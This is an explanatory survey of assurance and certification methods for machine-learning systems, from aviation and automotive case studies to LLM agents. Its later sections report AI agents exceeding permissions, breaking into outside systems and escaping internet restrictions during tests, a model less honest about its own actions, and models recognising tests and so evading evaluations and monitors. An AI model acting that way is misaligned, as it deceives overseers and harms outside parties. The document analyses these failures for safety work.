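The second V separates training from implementation, two steps that can each introduce errors. Objective LM-10 in EASA's guidance requires the team to verify the trained model against its requirements, and objective IMP-11 requires the same for the inference model. The process therefore requires evidence about the implementation gap, including the effects of quantisation, but does not provide a method for closing it.

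In *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center point out that the W-shaped process ends before operation begins. They propose adding a phase in which developers use records from service to produce improved versions of the network. They say it is still open how this phase would fit into certification and how much feedback developers need.

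The car industry and EASA, the European aviation regulator, use the term "operational design domain" (ODD) differently, which matters to anyone who combines their standards. In the car industry, the ODD covers the conditions for which the whole driving system is designed. EASA calls that the operational domain and uses ODD only for the learned component. The component's ODD can be wider than the system's domain, for example because training on a wider range of values improves results near the edges. A claim that a network works "throughout the ODD" can therefore mean something different for an aircraft than for a car.

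### Where the rules and standards stand

In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its Concept Paper, which sets out the W-shaped process and its objectives. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. Formal rules are to follow in a separate procedure, which began with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The table shows the position in October 2026.

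| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with little or no human involvement | Open for comment from 3 June to 12 August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Proposed on 10 November 2025, with three months for comments |
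| Second NPA | Applies the general specifications to the rules of each aviation domain | Due in 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning | Draft, not yet published |

When the first proposal appeared, Unmanned Airspace reported that the second was planned for 2026. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal and Proposed Issue 03 among its recent work, but not the second proposal. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the current phase of EASA's programme runs until 2027.

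EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are jointly writing the standard ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026, and 30 June 2027 for supplementary documents on use cases and reinforcement learning. Christensen and colleagues compared the W-shaped process with a 2021 draft of the standard's central chapter, which may differ from the final text. The draft divides requirements into those for data and those for the model, much as EASA does, but prescribes objectives and outputs rather than a particular process. It also covers learned and conventional parts together. Like the W-shaped process, it does not cover operation.

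Outside aviation, the draft ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 addresses verification and validation analysis of AI systems in general.

### Objectives that teams may be unable to meet

Critics accept the general process but doubt that teams can meet all its objectives. As Christensen and colleagues summarise the criticism, teams can check some objectives only empirically and cannot verify others at all. *On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components* (de Grancey, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2024), the source of this criticism, applied the objectives to a network that imitates a standard model of the Earth's magnetic field. This should be an easy case, because the original model supplies the right answer for any input, but the paper still reported ambiguous definitions, prohibitive computing requirements and very limited theoretical guarantees.

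Objective LM-04 shows the difficulty. It requires a quantified limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. One of the simplest limits from statistical learning theory is

error rate on new inputs ≤ error rate in training + √((N · b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here N is the number of weights, b the number of bits per weight, n the number of independent training examples, and 1 − δ the confidence level. N and b appear because the limit has to hold for whichever of the 2^(N · b) possible networks training selects. With a million examples, 32-bit weights and 95 per cent confidence, the added term is 33 percentage points for a network with 10,000 weights. For ten million weights it exceeds 1,000 percentage points, which makes the limit useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

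Researchers have found tighter limits, but according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), EASA acknowledges in its guidance that such limits are typically too loose for large networks. Proposed Issue 03 splits the objective into an a priori part and an a posteriori part. Testing the finished network on new examples gives a much tighter limit, because the number of weights no longer matters. With a million independent test examples, the limit is about 0.12 percentage points above the test error rate. But this is an empirical result, as the critics said, and it applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test examples.

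In its Concept Paper, EASA promises to complete the acceptable ways of meeting its objectives as research and industrial standards progress. It set up a research project, MLEAP, to look for practicable methods. EASA also concedes in its 2026 conference paper that the behaviour of a learned system may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts. Publishing the objectives first lets manufacturers know early what the regulator will want, but applicants cannot be sure which evidence will be enough until the methods exist.

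The 2026 paper by Christensen and colleagues gives a more specific answer for collision avoidance, where a large table already lists the correct advice for every combination of inputs on a grid and the network compresses that table. Their program runs the network on every grid point and stores the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. In operation, the system first looks up the nearest grid point in the stored corrections and uses the network only if the point is absent. This combination, called a Safety Net, agrees with the original table at every grid point, so no statistical limit is needed there.

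Christensen and colleagues tested the method on simplified systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance. The networks alone were right at 99.65 and 97.77 per cent of grid points, respectively. The complete Safety Nets took up 4.8 and 223 mebibytes, and training took 77 and 269 hours on one workstation. They compare these sizes with at least 4,096 mebibytes for a table-based version of the real system, which covers far more situations. But the simplified systems have only about 2.2 million and 36 million grid points, so plain tables of advice at one byte per point would need about 2 and 35 mebibytes, less than the Safety Nets. A more compact list of corrections could reduce the vertical Safety Net to an estimated 20 mebibytes.

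The argument for certification requires a table of correct answers, but it does not depend on saving memory. Nobody has such a table for the pedestrian camera. Even where a table exists, the argument does not show whether the advice for the nearest grid point is right for an aircraft between grid points.

How much the criticism matters also depends on the consequences of failure. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a learned system whose failure would have minor effects can meet every objective of the existing airborne standards, given certain assumptions about how the team develops it. Christensen and colleagues consider the standard methods insufficient for more critical functions.

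### Duties under the EU AI Act

Laws on general-purpose AI show a similar mismatch. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) compares 21 demands from laws and other governance texts with the evidence that verifiers can supply. One demand comes from Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The paper argues that behavioural tests cannot show that something, such as a hidden objective, is absent, and that verifiers lack the model access needed for stronger evidence.

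Such a mapping can direct research towards missing evidence, but it involves judgement. The paper acknowledges that its ratings partly reflect what verifiers ought to be able to supply, and that reviewers may disagree about borderline cases. Only four of the 21 rows, including the one on Article 55, were checked against the primary legal text.

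## Projects that took one system through several stages

A few projects have each taken one AI system through several lifecycle stages and published an account of the work. These accounts show which results carried over from one stage to the next and where the team had to rely on judgement.

### SMIRK: emergency braking for pedestrians

SMIRK brakes a car that is about to hit a pedestrian. It runs only in a driving simulator, and its code, data and safety documents are public. Swedish research institutes and engineering companies built it to demonstrate a complete AMLAS safety case for a learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* follows the component through all six AMLAS stages, from hazard analysis to tests of the installed component.

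The team kept the ODD very small: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. SMIRK decides whether to brake in four steps:

1. The radar reports an object that the car will hit within four seconds if neither changes course or speed.
2. A network with about 7.5 million parameters searches the camera image for a pedestrian.
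3. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, compresses the image and reconstructs it. A large difference between the original and the reconstruction means that the image is unlike the training data, and SMIRK then ignores the object.
4. A few fixed rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.

The hazard analysis found that SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. It could also brake hard for no reason, which the driver can't counteract. The team therefore limited both missed pedestrians and false detections.

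The simulator produced 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with geometric shapes. The team used different figures for training, internal tests and final verification. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network carried out the final verification on 208,884 images, with these results:

| Requirement | Limit in the verification | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
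| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, as a share of all images | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved this, but it also rejected many real pedestrians, which raised the number of misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. In the internal tests, the detector had raised this number only from 173 to 193.

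The verification images contained three figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. According to the published counts, the detector added 13 misses for the woman, 203 for the child and 2,546 for the construction worker over all distances. None of the training figures was a construction worker, so the detector probably treated his appearance as unfamiliar. He appears in a third of all the verification images. If the same share holds within 50 metres, SMIRK missed him in about eight per cent of his images at that range. That is more than the seven per cent allowed for pedestrians in general, and SMIRK is also required to recognise people whatever they look like. However, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* names children as the most difficult group and concludes that SMIRK met all the requirements.

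The written requirement allows two or more misses in only one per cent of five-image sequences, but the verification allowed three per cent. The complete component, at 2.3 per cent, meets the limit used in verification but not the written requirement. AMLAS calls for a trace from each requirement to its test, but a person still has to check that the limits match.

To test the whole braking system, the team chose 25 of the 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left about a second to stop. SMIRK did not brake for any of the geometric shapes.

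The result is an argument, backed by tests but no formal proof, that the component works in one simulator under ideal conditions. The 208,884 images are far from independent, since they show the same three people on the same kind of road. The evidence that the component avoids needless braking is weaker still, because the only other objects tested were shapes such as cubes and pyramids, while a real car would encounter things like dogs and litter bins. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* lists the limited value of simulated negative examples among its main lessons and warns against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

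The tests count a detection as false if the box the network draws overlaps too little with the correct box. That box may still contain a pedestrian, in which case braking would be right. The team therefore needed to test the whole system as well as the network's output on single images.

### TaxiNet: from failures to a retrained network

TaxiNet is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Boeing developed it for the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. A camera on the right wing supplies images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into steering commands. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

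Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) took an existing aircraft taxiing system through specification, testing, debugging and retraining in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They used VerifAI, a toolkit they call a unified framework for these tasks. VerifAI links the stages through a short program, written in the language Scenic, that describes the conditions to simulate and how likely each one is. The same program can generate test runs and training images.

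The program varied the aircraft's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Because the aircraft could start up to eight metres from the centreline, Fremont and colleagues relaxed the requirement to give it ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line. It then had to stay there until the end of the 30-second run. VerifAI calculated the robustness of each run, a measure of how much a run meets or breaks a rule by.

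In more than 4,000 simulated runs, the original TaxiNet met the requirement only 55.2 per cent of the time, and in 9.1 per cent of runs the aircraft left the runway. Plots of the robustness against each condition showed that TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim, and that the aircraft veered off the runway where another runway crossed it and hid the markings.

Performance also fluctuated sharply during clear afternoons, even though the images were bright. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the failures with the true position and direction in place of the network's estimates. The controller then met the requirement every time, so the network's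 errors had caused all of these failures.

They trained new networks on the same number of images as the original, chosen in different ways:

| Version | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New images, conditions drawn at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images, conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

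The last version did better near the crossing but worse along the rest of the runway, because it had fewer training images from there. Adding images of known failures did not always help. When Fremont and colleagues trained the second version further with extra images of the crossing, its success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent. Using the same number of extra images from all conditions instead raised the rate to 85 per cent.

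The project ended without a guarantee. Fremont and colleagues say that a failure rate of 14 per cent is too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype nobody intends to deploy. They went through the loop only once, in one flight simulator. The comparison also favoured the new networks, because their training images and test runs came from the same or a similar Scenic program. An airport with different markings could give a different result.

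### From failure rates to the probability of leaving the runway

Probabilistic model checking can calculate how single wrong estimates combine into a failure, which a success rate from simulated runs does not show. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes how to combine probabilistic model checking with reachability analysis. The method divides the possible situations into cells, assigns probabilities to the moves between them and calculates the chance of reaching a forbidden cell. For a system like TaxiNet, the probabilities could come from the camera network's measured error rates.

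Suppose an aircraft can be in the middle of the runway, to one side or off the runway, and the network makes one estimate per second. In the middle, five per cent of the estimates are wrong, and a wrong estimate moves the aircraft to one side. From there, a correct estimate brings it back to the middle and a wrong one takes it off the runway. If ten per cent of the estimates at the side are wrong, the aircraft has about a 13 per cent chance of leaving the runway within 30 seconds.

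If the wrong estimate came from a lasting shadow, so that the next estimate is wrong 80 per cent of the time, the probability rises to about 69 per cent. A test on images taken from the middle of the runway would give an error rate of five per cent in both cases. The calculation is exact, but the result holds only if the table of probabilities correctly describes how errors follow one another, which can only be established with data.

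### EASA's projects with industry

EASA worked with Daedalean, a company that develops machine-learning systems for aircraft, on two more general projects called CoDANN (Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks). They studied what assurance such systems would need. The first project used visual landing guidance as its example, as AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* mentions. It produced the W-shaped process. The second lasted ten months and covered putting a trained network on aircraft hardware, explaining its results and including it in the safety assessment of the whole system.

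EASA (2021) concluded from the first project that using neural networks in safety-critical applications is feasible. The announcement gives no failure rates or other test results to support this, so the conclusion is best read as a judgement that a suitable process exists. EASA used findings from both projects in its draft guidance of April 2021.

EASA commissioned MLEAP, its search for practicable methods, from Airbus Protect, the French metrology institute LNE and Numalis, a company that makes verification tools. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024, with a budget of €1,457,400 according to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. The contractors tried out methods on three aviation tasks:

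- transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of at most ten per cent wrong words
- finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95 per cent
- avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft (ACAS Xu)

For data, the contractors tested methods for checking whether a data set is complete and represents the conditions of use. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect this and drew on more than 80 references. None of the methods could measure even some of these factors separately. The contractors call the results fuzzy and say that experts have to interpret them. The methods gave some useful information about tables and images, but none about the speech recordings.

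This gap affects every later stage. If nobody can measure how well the data represent the ODD, people must rely on expert opinion to conclude that a system that works on the test set will also work in the ODD.

To assess generalisation, the contractors calculated limits on how much worse a network may perform on new data. The results were precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep networks. The contractors also warn that some published measures give better values to networks that generalise worse. Two methods meant to compensate for the ACAS Xu network's unbalanced training data did not clearly improve generalisation. The contractors point out that a target such as 95 per cent accuracy does not specify how the remaining errors are distributed, and the 0.93 in the AMLAS example has the same weakness.

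For robustness, the contractors found that current tools can mostly verify only local properties. Global verification was possible only in some cases with few input values. Most tools came from universities, though some industrial ones were beginning to appear. The contractors recommend combining three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Where the report considers it suitable | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
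| Statistical tests | Stability, bias and variance | Samples cannot cover a space with many dimensions |
| Formal proof | Stability and the states a system can reach | Large networks allow mostly local proofs |
| Trials and expert assessment | Low-criticality uses and specific catastrophic scenarios | Less confidence in the result |

MLEAP ended with a recommended development pipeline and a checklist rather than a guarantee for any of the three systems. EASA (2024) said the findings would support its rulemaking. According to its disclaimer, the report expresses the contractors' opinion and does not bind the agency.

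### Third-party assurance in two organisations

In all these projects, the developers or their partners produced the evidence. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process for outside assessors to examine a system from the first idea to monitoring. The assessor interviews everyone from managers to the people the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a table of good practice to grade each stage on a four-point scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for how people worked and what they produced.

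Kim and colleagues tried the process on a tool for tagging business documents in a private firm and on a system for allocating housing assistance in a public agency. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They then asked six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance for their opinion of the process.

The interviews revealed problems that testing a network would not find. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool to show that the firm was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool could work. Nobody had adequately consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool got a poor reception in testing and never went into service. In the housing project, an end user wanted to know how the model affected people but could not find out. Three successive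 teams had worked on the model, and knowledge had been lost along the way.

These are validation failures at the first stage of the lifecycle. But the interviews took place after the firm had abandoned the tagging tool, and a failure is easier to explain afterwards than to predict. The pilots therefore do not show that an assessor would have stopped the project in time.

The trial also covered only half of the process. Kim and colleagues did not collect either system's data, performance measurements or documentation, so they could not test the part that grades results. They interviewed no one from the communities that the systems affect. They revised the process between the two pilots, which is reasonable for a prototype but means they tested the revised version only once.

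The experts mostly thought the process was complete and usable, but they judged it from a ten-minute presentation. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked for submitting to outside assurance. Another thought the process was less suitable for general-purpose AI. Part of the funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and do not claim that the process improves systems.

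### Is joining the stages better than checking them separately?

None of these projects compared a unified framework with separate checks by a team that had the same system, time and money, and before-and-after figures cannot replace that comparison. TaxiNet's success rate rose by about 31 percentage points, but 27 of them came from the first retraining, which used new images from a wide range of conditions. A team without VerifAI might also have collected more varied images. The special treatment of the runway crossing, which did depend on the failure analysis, added at most four points.

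There is better evidence that work across several stages reveals defects which one kind of check can miss:

| Project | Defect | Check that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | The anomaly detector rejects many images of a construction worker | A test of the pedestrian network alone |
| SMIRK | The verification uses a looser limit than the requirement | Any test that takes its limit as given |
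| TaxiNet | Shadows on clear afternoons lead the aircraft off its line | An image test that reports only an average error |
| Document tagging | The intended users do not want the tool | Any test of the trained model |

These examples do not prove that finding the defects required a unified framework. A careful image test, with separate results for each hour of the day, might have found TaxiNet's problem with shadows. SMIRK's records from different stages showed both defects, yet the team still declared the requirements met, so even a complete set of linked documents is useful only if someone compares them.

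The projects also linked their stages less tightly than the proof about the car in the crosswind, where changing the network file makes the final proof fail. In SMIRK and the third-party trial, people transferred results between stages by hand. VerifAI automated part of the link between testing and retraining, but it produced a better network and a new success rate rather than a premise for a proof.

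None of these projects has published field data that would test its claims. SMIRK and TaxiNet ran in simulators. MLEAP examined aviation data and models but reported no results from service. Of the two tools in the third-party trial, one never entered service and the other was still in testing. These projects have therefore barely tested monitoring and updating, the stages at which a guarantee is most likely to stop holding.

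Kim and colleagues propose the missing comparison for their own process, which would follow teams over the whole life of a system and compare those that use the process with those that keep their existing practices. For technical frameworks, researchers could run a similar comparison more quickly by planting known defects at different stages of one system and giving two teams the same budget to find them. The teams would also need to record their working hours and computing time, because a team that finds more defects may only have used more of both.

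## Large language models and general-purpose agents

A large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, accepts any text, and people ask it for almost anything. SMIRK, by contrast, only had to recognise one kind of object on one kind of road. A language model connected to tools such as a browser, a mail account or a program that runs code becomes an agent, and its outputs change things outside the conversation. Nobody can write a formula for the right answer to every request, and many language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the 2026 verifier competition. Developers therefore use test cases as the specification and test results as the evidence, and rely on checks of individual actions and on monitoring to catch what the tests missed.

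### A specification made of test cases

Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, gives this practice a formal definition. An evaluation-led specification consists of an evaluation set D, some measures m₁ to m_J and a limit τ_j for each measure:

S = (D, {m_j}, {τ_j})

The acceptance region contains every configuration c that meets all the limits:

A(S) = {c : m_j(B(c), D) ≤ τ_j for every j}

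For measures such as accuracy, where higher is better, the inequality is reversed. B(c) is the observable behaviour of the configuration c, which comprises the code, the data, the feature definitions, the weights, the prompt and the computing environment. Suppose a bank wants its assistant to give wrong information about fees in at most 1 per cent of conversations. D could be 2,000 past conversations with the right answers attached. If someone rewrites the assistant's standing instructions, the weights stay the same, but the configuration is new and the old result does not cover it.

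A team can only estimate the error rate from a sample, so Alenezi adds a validation gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects the configuration c. The gate is statistically sound at level δ if it accepts an unacceptable configuration with probability at most δ. This bound still holds when there are several measures, because an unacceptable configuration breaks at least one limit, and the gate can accept it only if the test for that limit wrongly passes it, which has probability at most δ.

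Repeated attempts make a gate less reliable. If a team submits 20 unacceptable versions to a gate with δ = 0.05, using fresh test cases each time, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the team reuses the same cases, developers learn which ones the system fails and can tune it to them.

Grading also introduces errors. Another language model often grades the answers. If it misses one in five wrong answers and never marks a right answer wrong, an assistant with a true error rate of 1.2 per cent will have a measured rate of 0.96 per cent, which would meet a 1 per cent limit.

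The definition also doesn't require D to be representative. The formula for clean test runs applies only if D is a random sample of real conversations, and D stops being one when the bank introduces a new card and customers ask new questions. Alenezi therefore states the goal as a condition to maintain at every time t, c_t ∈ A(S_t), in which both the system and the specification change. A team can satisfy this condition by improving the assistant or by loosening the limits, so it matters who may edit S.

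### A narrow property with a proof

Some properties of language models are simple enough to prove. Suppose a developer puts a filter in front of a model, and the filter, itself a smaller language model, blocks harmful requests. An attacker may try to get a harmful request past it by adding a string of meaningless tokens at the end. A method known as erase-and-check rules this out for strings of up to d tokens:

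1. Run the filter on the whole request.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again, until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the request if the filter objects to any of these versions.

If the attacker adds at most d tokens to a request that the filter would have blocked, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure blocks it. This assumes that the added text does not change how the original divides into tokens. The proof holds for a filter of any size because it does not depend on how the filter works.

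With d = 20 and a request of 120 tokens, the filter runs 21 times, on an average of 110 tokens. If computation grows in proportion to parameters and tokens, a filter with seven billion parameters would add about 37 per cent to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model that writes a 500-token answer. A filter with 100 million parameters would add about half a per cent. Running the filter 21 times also gives it 21 chances, instead of one, to raise a false alarm on a harmless request. If the attacker can scatter the 20 tokens anywhere in the request, there are about 3 × 10²² ways to remove them, far too many to try.

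The theorem does not cover harmful requests that the filter misses from the start, including any that the attacker has reworded. Only an evaluation set can show how common those are.

### Checks on tool calls and monitoring in use

An agent's tool calls are easier to check than its prose because they have a fixed form. For a call such as pay(account, amount), a conventional program can refuse payment unless the account is on an approved list and the day's total stays below £500. Engineers can prove that program correct with tools like those Airbus uses. The proof holds whichever model makes the call, just as the proof about a car's fallback controller does not depend on the car's neural network.

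Checking permission for each call does not control what several calls do together. An agent that is allowed to read customer files and send emails can leak a file by doing one after the other. A rule could forbid emails to outsiders after the agent has read a file, but it would also block many legitimate messages. If the tool runs arbitrary code, the argument of the call is a program, and by Rice's theorem no checker can always decide exactly what such programs will do. Developers then isolate the agent in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, and monitor it.

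Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the tool actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computation of the runs it covers. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Its teams should pause the activity if the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false.

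That can be too slow to prevent harm, since an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions in an hour. For long sessions inside the company, OpenAI introduced a monitor that can pause the agent and ask the user to look. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had taken misaligned actions, meaning actions contrary to what its developers or users intended. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replays tested only known failures, so the monitor could miss a much larger share of new kinds of failure.

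### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance for highly capable systems, because every conclusion from a test assumes that later inputs will resemble the test inputs. They propose a family of methods with three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
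- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system or a single output meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model lets the verifier draw conclusions about the outcomes of an agent's outputs as well as the outputs themselves. The equations of motion play the same role in reachability analysis.

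One of their examples is a language model that translates programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Suppose the C program contains a function that returns (a + b)/2 for two whole numbers and drops any fraction. The claim that the translation is correct involves all the components:

- The world model states what the rest of the program can pass to the function, for instance whole numbers from 0 to one million.
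- The specification requires the Rust function to return the same result as the C function for all such inputs.
- The verifier compares the two functions for every permitted pair at once.

The language model might write a + (b − a)/2, which looks equivalent. For a = 3 and b = 2, the C function returns 2, but the Rust version returns 3, because integer division truncates −1/2 to 0. The verifier reports this pair, and the language model revises the function to add half the difference to the smaller number. The verifier can then prove that the two functions agree.

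The proof about this function did not require analysing the language model, and it still holds after the developer replaces that model. But the proof depends on the world model. If the program passes the function two numbers above 1.1 billion, their sum overflows C's usual 32-bit int, and the theorem does not apply.

The paper also describes a household robot that must not harm anyone, an agent that screens orders for synthetic DNA, and another that designs climate interventions. Their world models have to cover human behaviour, the link between molecules and disease, and the atmosphere, respectively.

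Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. A standardised set of tests, such as an evaluation-led specification, is at level 2. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read.

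### The world model, harm and the size of the proof

Critics can object that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 1,000, the probability is 90 per cent after 100 steps but only 37 per cent after 1,000. Keeping it at 99 per cent over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000. The estimate of ε also has to come from data, which again means assuming that the future will resemble the past. The paper suggests approving a system for limited periods and verifying it again before each new one, which keeps the number of steps in each period small.

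Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is plausible, but such a model might exist only as billions of weights that nobody can read. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable, so they would instead let the model allow a set of human behaviours and require a proof of safety for each. This guarantee is strong, but it may prevent a robot from ever moving if the set includes someone diving under its wheels.

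Even a highly accurate model can lead a planner to choose a dangerous plan. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that planning can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If a model judges 999 of 1,000 plans correctly but rates one dangerous plan as the best, a planner that always picks the top-rated plan will pick the dangerous one.

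The proponents' most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This answers the objection that the approach assumes too much, but it does not help a team that cannot write the model down. Testing in the real environment does not require such a model.

Harm is equally difficult to specify. Whether a piece of advice is harmful can depend on who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may match harm in ordinary situations and stop matching it once a system optimises for the substitute. The paper offers several ways round this:

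- Specify the whole system, since "the car must not hit anyone" is easier to formalise than "this image shows a pedestrian".
- Use a condition that is stricter than necessary but sufficient for safety.
- Learn the specification from human judgements, although the same data usually fit many different preferences.
- Let AI systems look for cases in which two proposed specifications disagree.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend starting with narrow devices, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. This is the most convincing part of the proposal because people can list forbidden sequences without defining harm in general.

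The remaining objection is that formal proofs take a great deal of specialised work, even for fairly simple software. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to take over much of this work. They propose training a system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. Finding a proof is hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so nobody would have to trust the system that found it. Checking single outputs, as in the translation example, also avoids proofs about the language model's weights. The difficulty is then the size of the world model.

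Two years later, this is still mostly a research programme. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) finds that existing methods for verifying agents as they learn either require an accurate explicit model of the dangers or fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large domains. Delgrange proposes world models that also estimate where they are reliable. For example, a warehouse robot might discover a shortcut that its model predicts is safe only because the training data contained no forklifts there. The verifier should then mark the route as uncertified. The paper sets out this agenda but does not test it.

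Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety "probably infeasible". It wants developers to make a clear, checkable argument instead, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

### Models that recognise tests

An evaluation supports a claim about later use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model that recognises a test may not. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 2 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If r is the share of tests it recognises, and the other tests resemble real tasks, then

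measured rate = (1 − r) · rate in use

With r at 90 per cent, the evaluation gives a rate of 0.2 per cent. This figure is wrong, and adding more tests makes it more precise without correcting it.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. Such a threshold could let developers use the measured rate to bound the true rate. If r is certain to be at most 10 per cent, the true rate is at most the measured rate divided by 0.9. But developers can count only the cases they notice, for instance when the model mentions the test in its reasoning, so the count gives a lower limit on r rather than the upper limit this correction needs.

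Monitoring has a related weakness. Many models work through a task in writing before answering, and monitors read this chain of thought. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits it. To preserve this source of evidence, OpenAI advises against letting automated graders see the reasoning during training.

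InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) nevertheless reports that OpenAI has found monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. A detection rate measured on one model therefore cannot be assumed to hold for its successor, even if the monitor stays the same.

Evaluations can still stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without the user's permission. Comparing two versions on the same tests can be informative even if both recognise some of them as tests, provided they do so about equally often.

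### Tests that caused harm

AI agents can affect outside systems while they are still being tested or trained, whereas laboratory errors by the aircraft and cars in earlier examples have no effect outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. In September, an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

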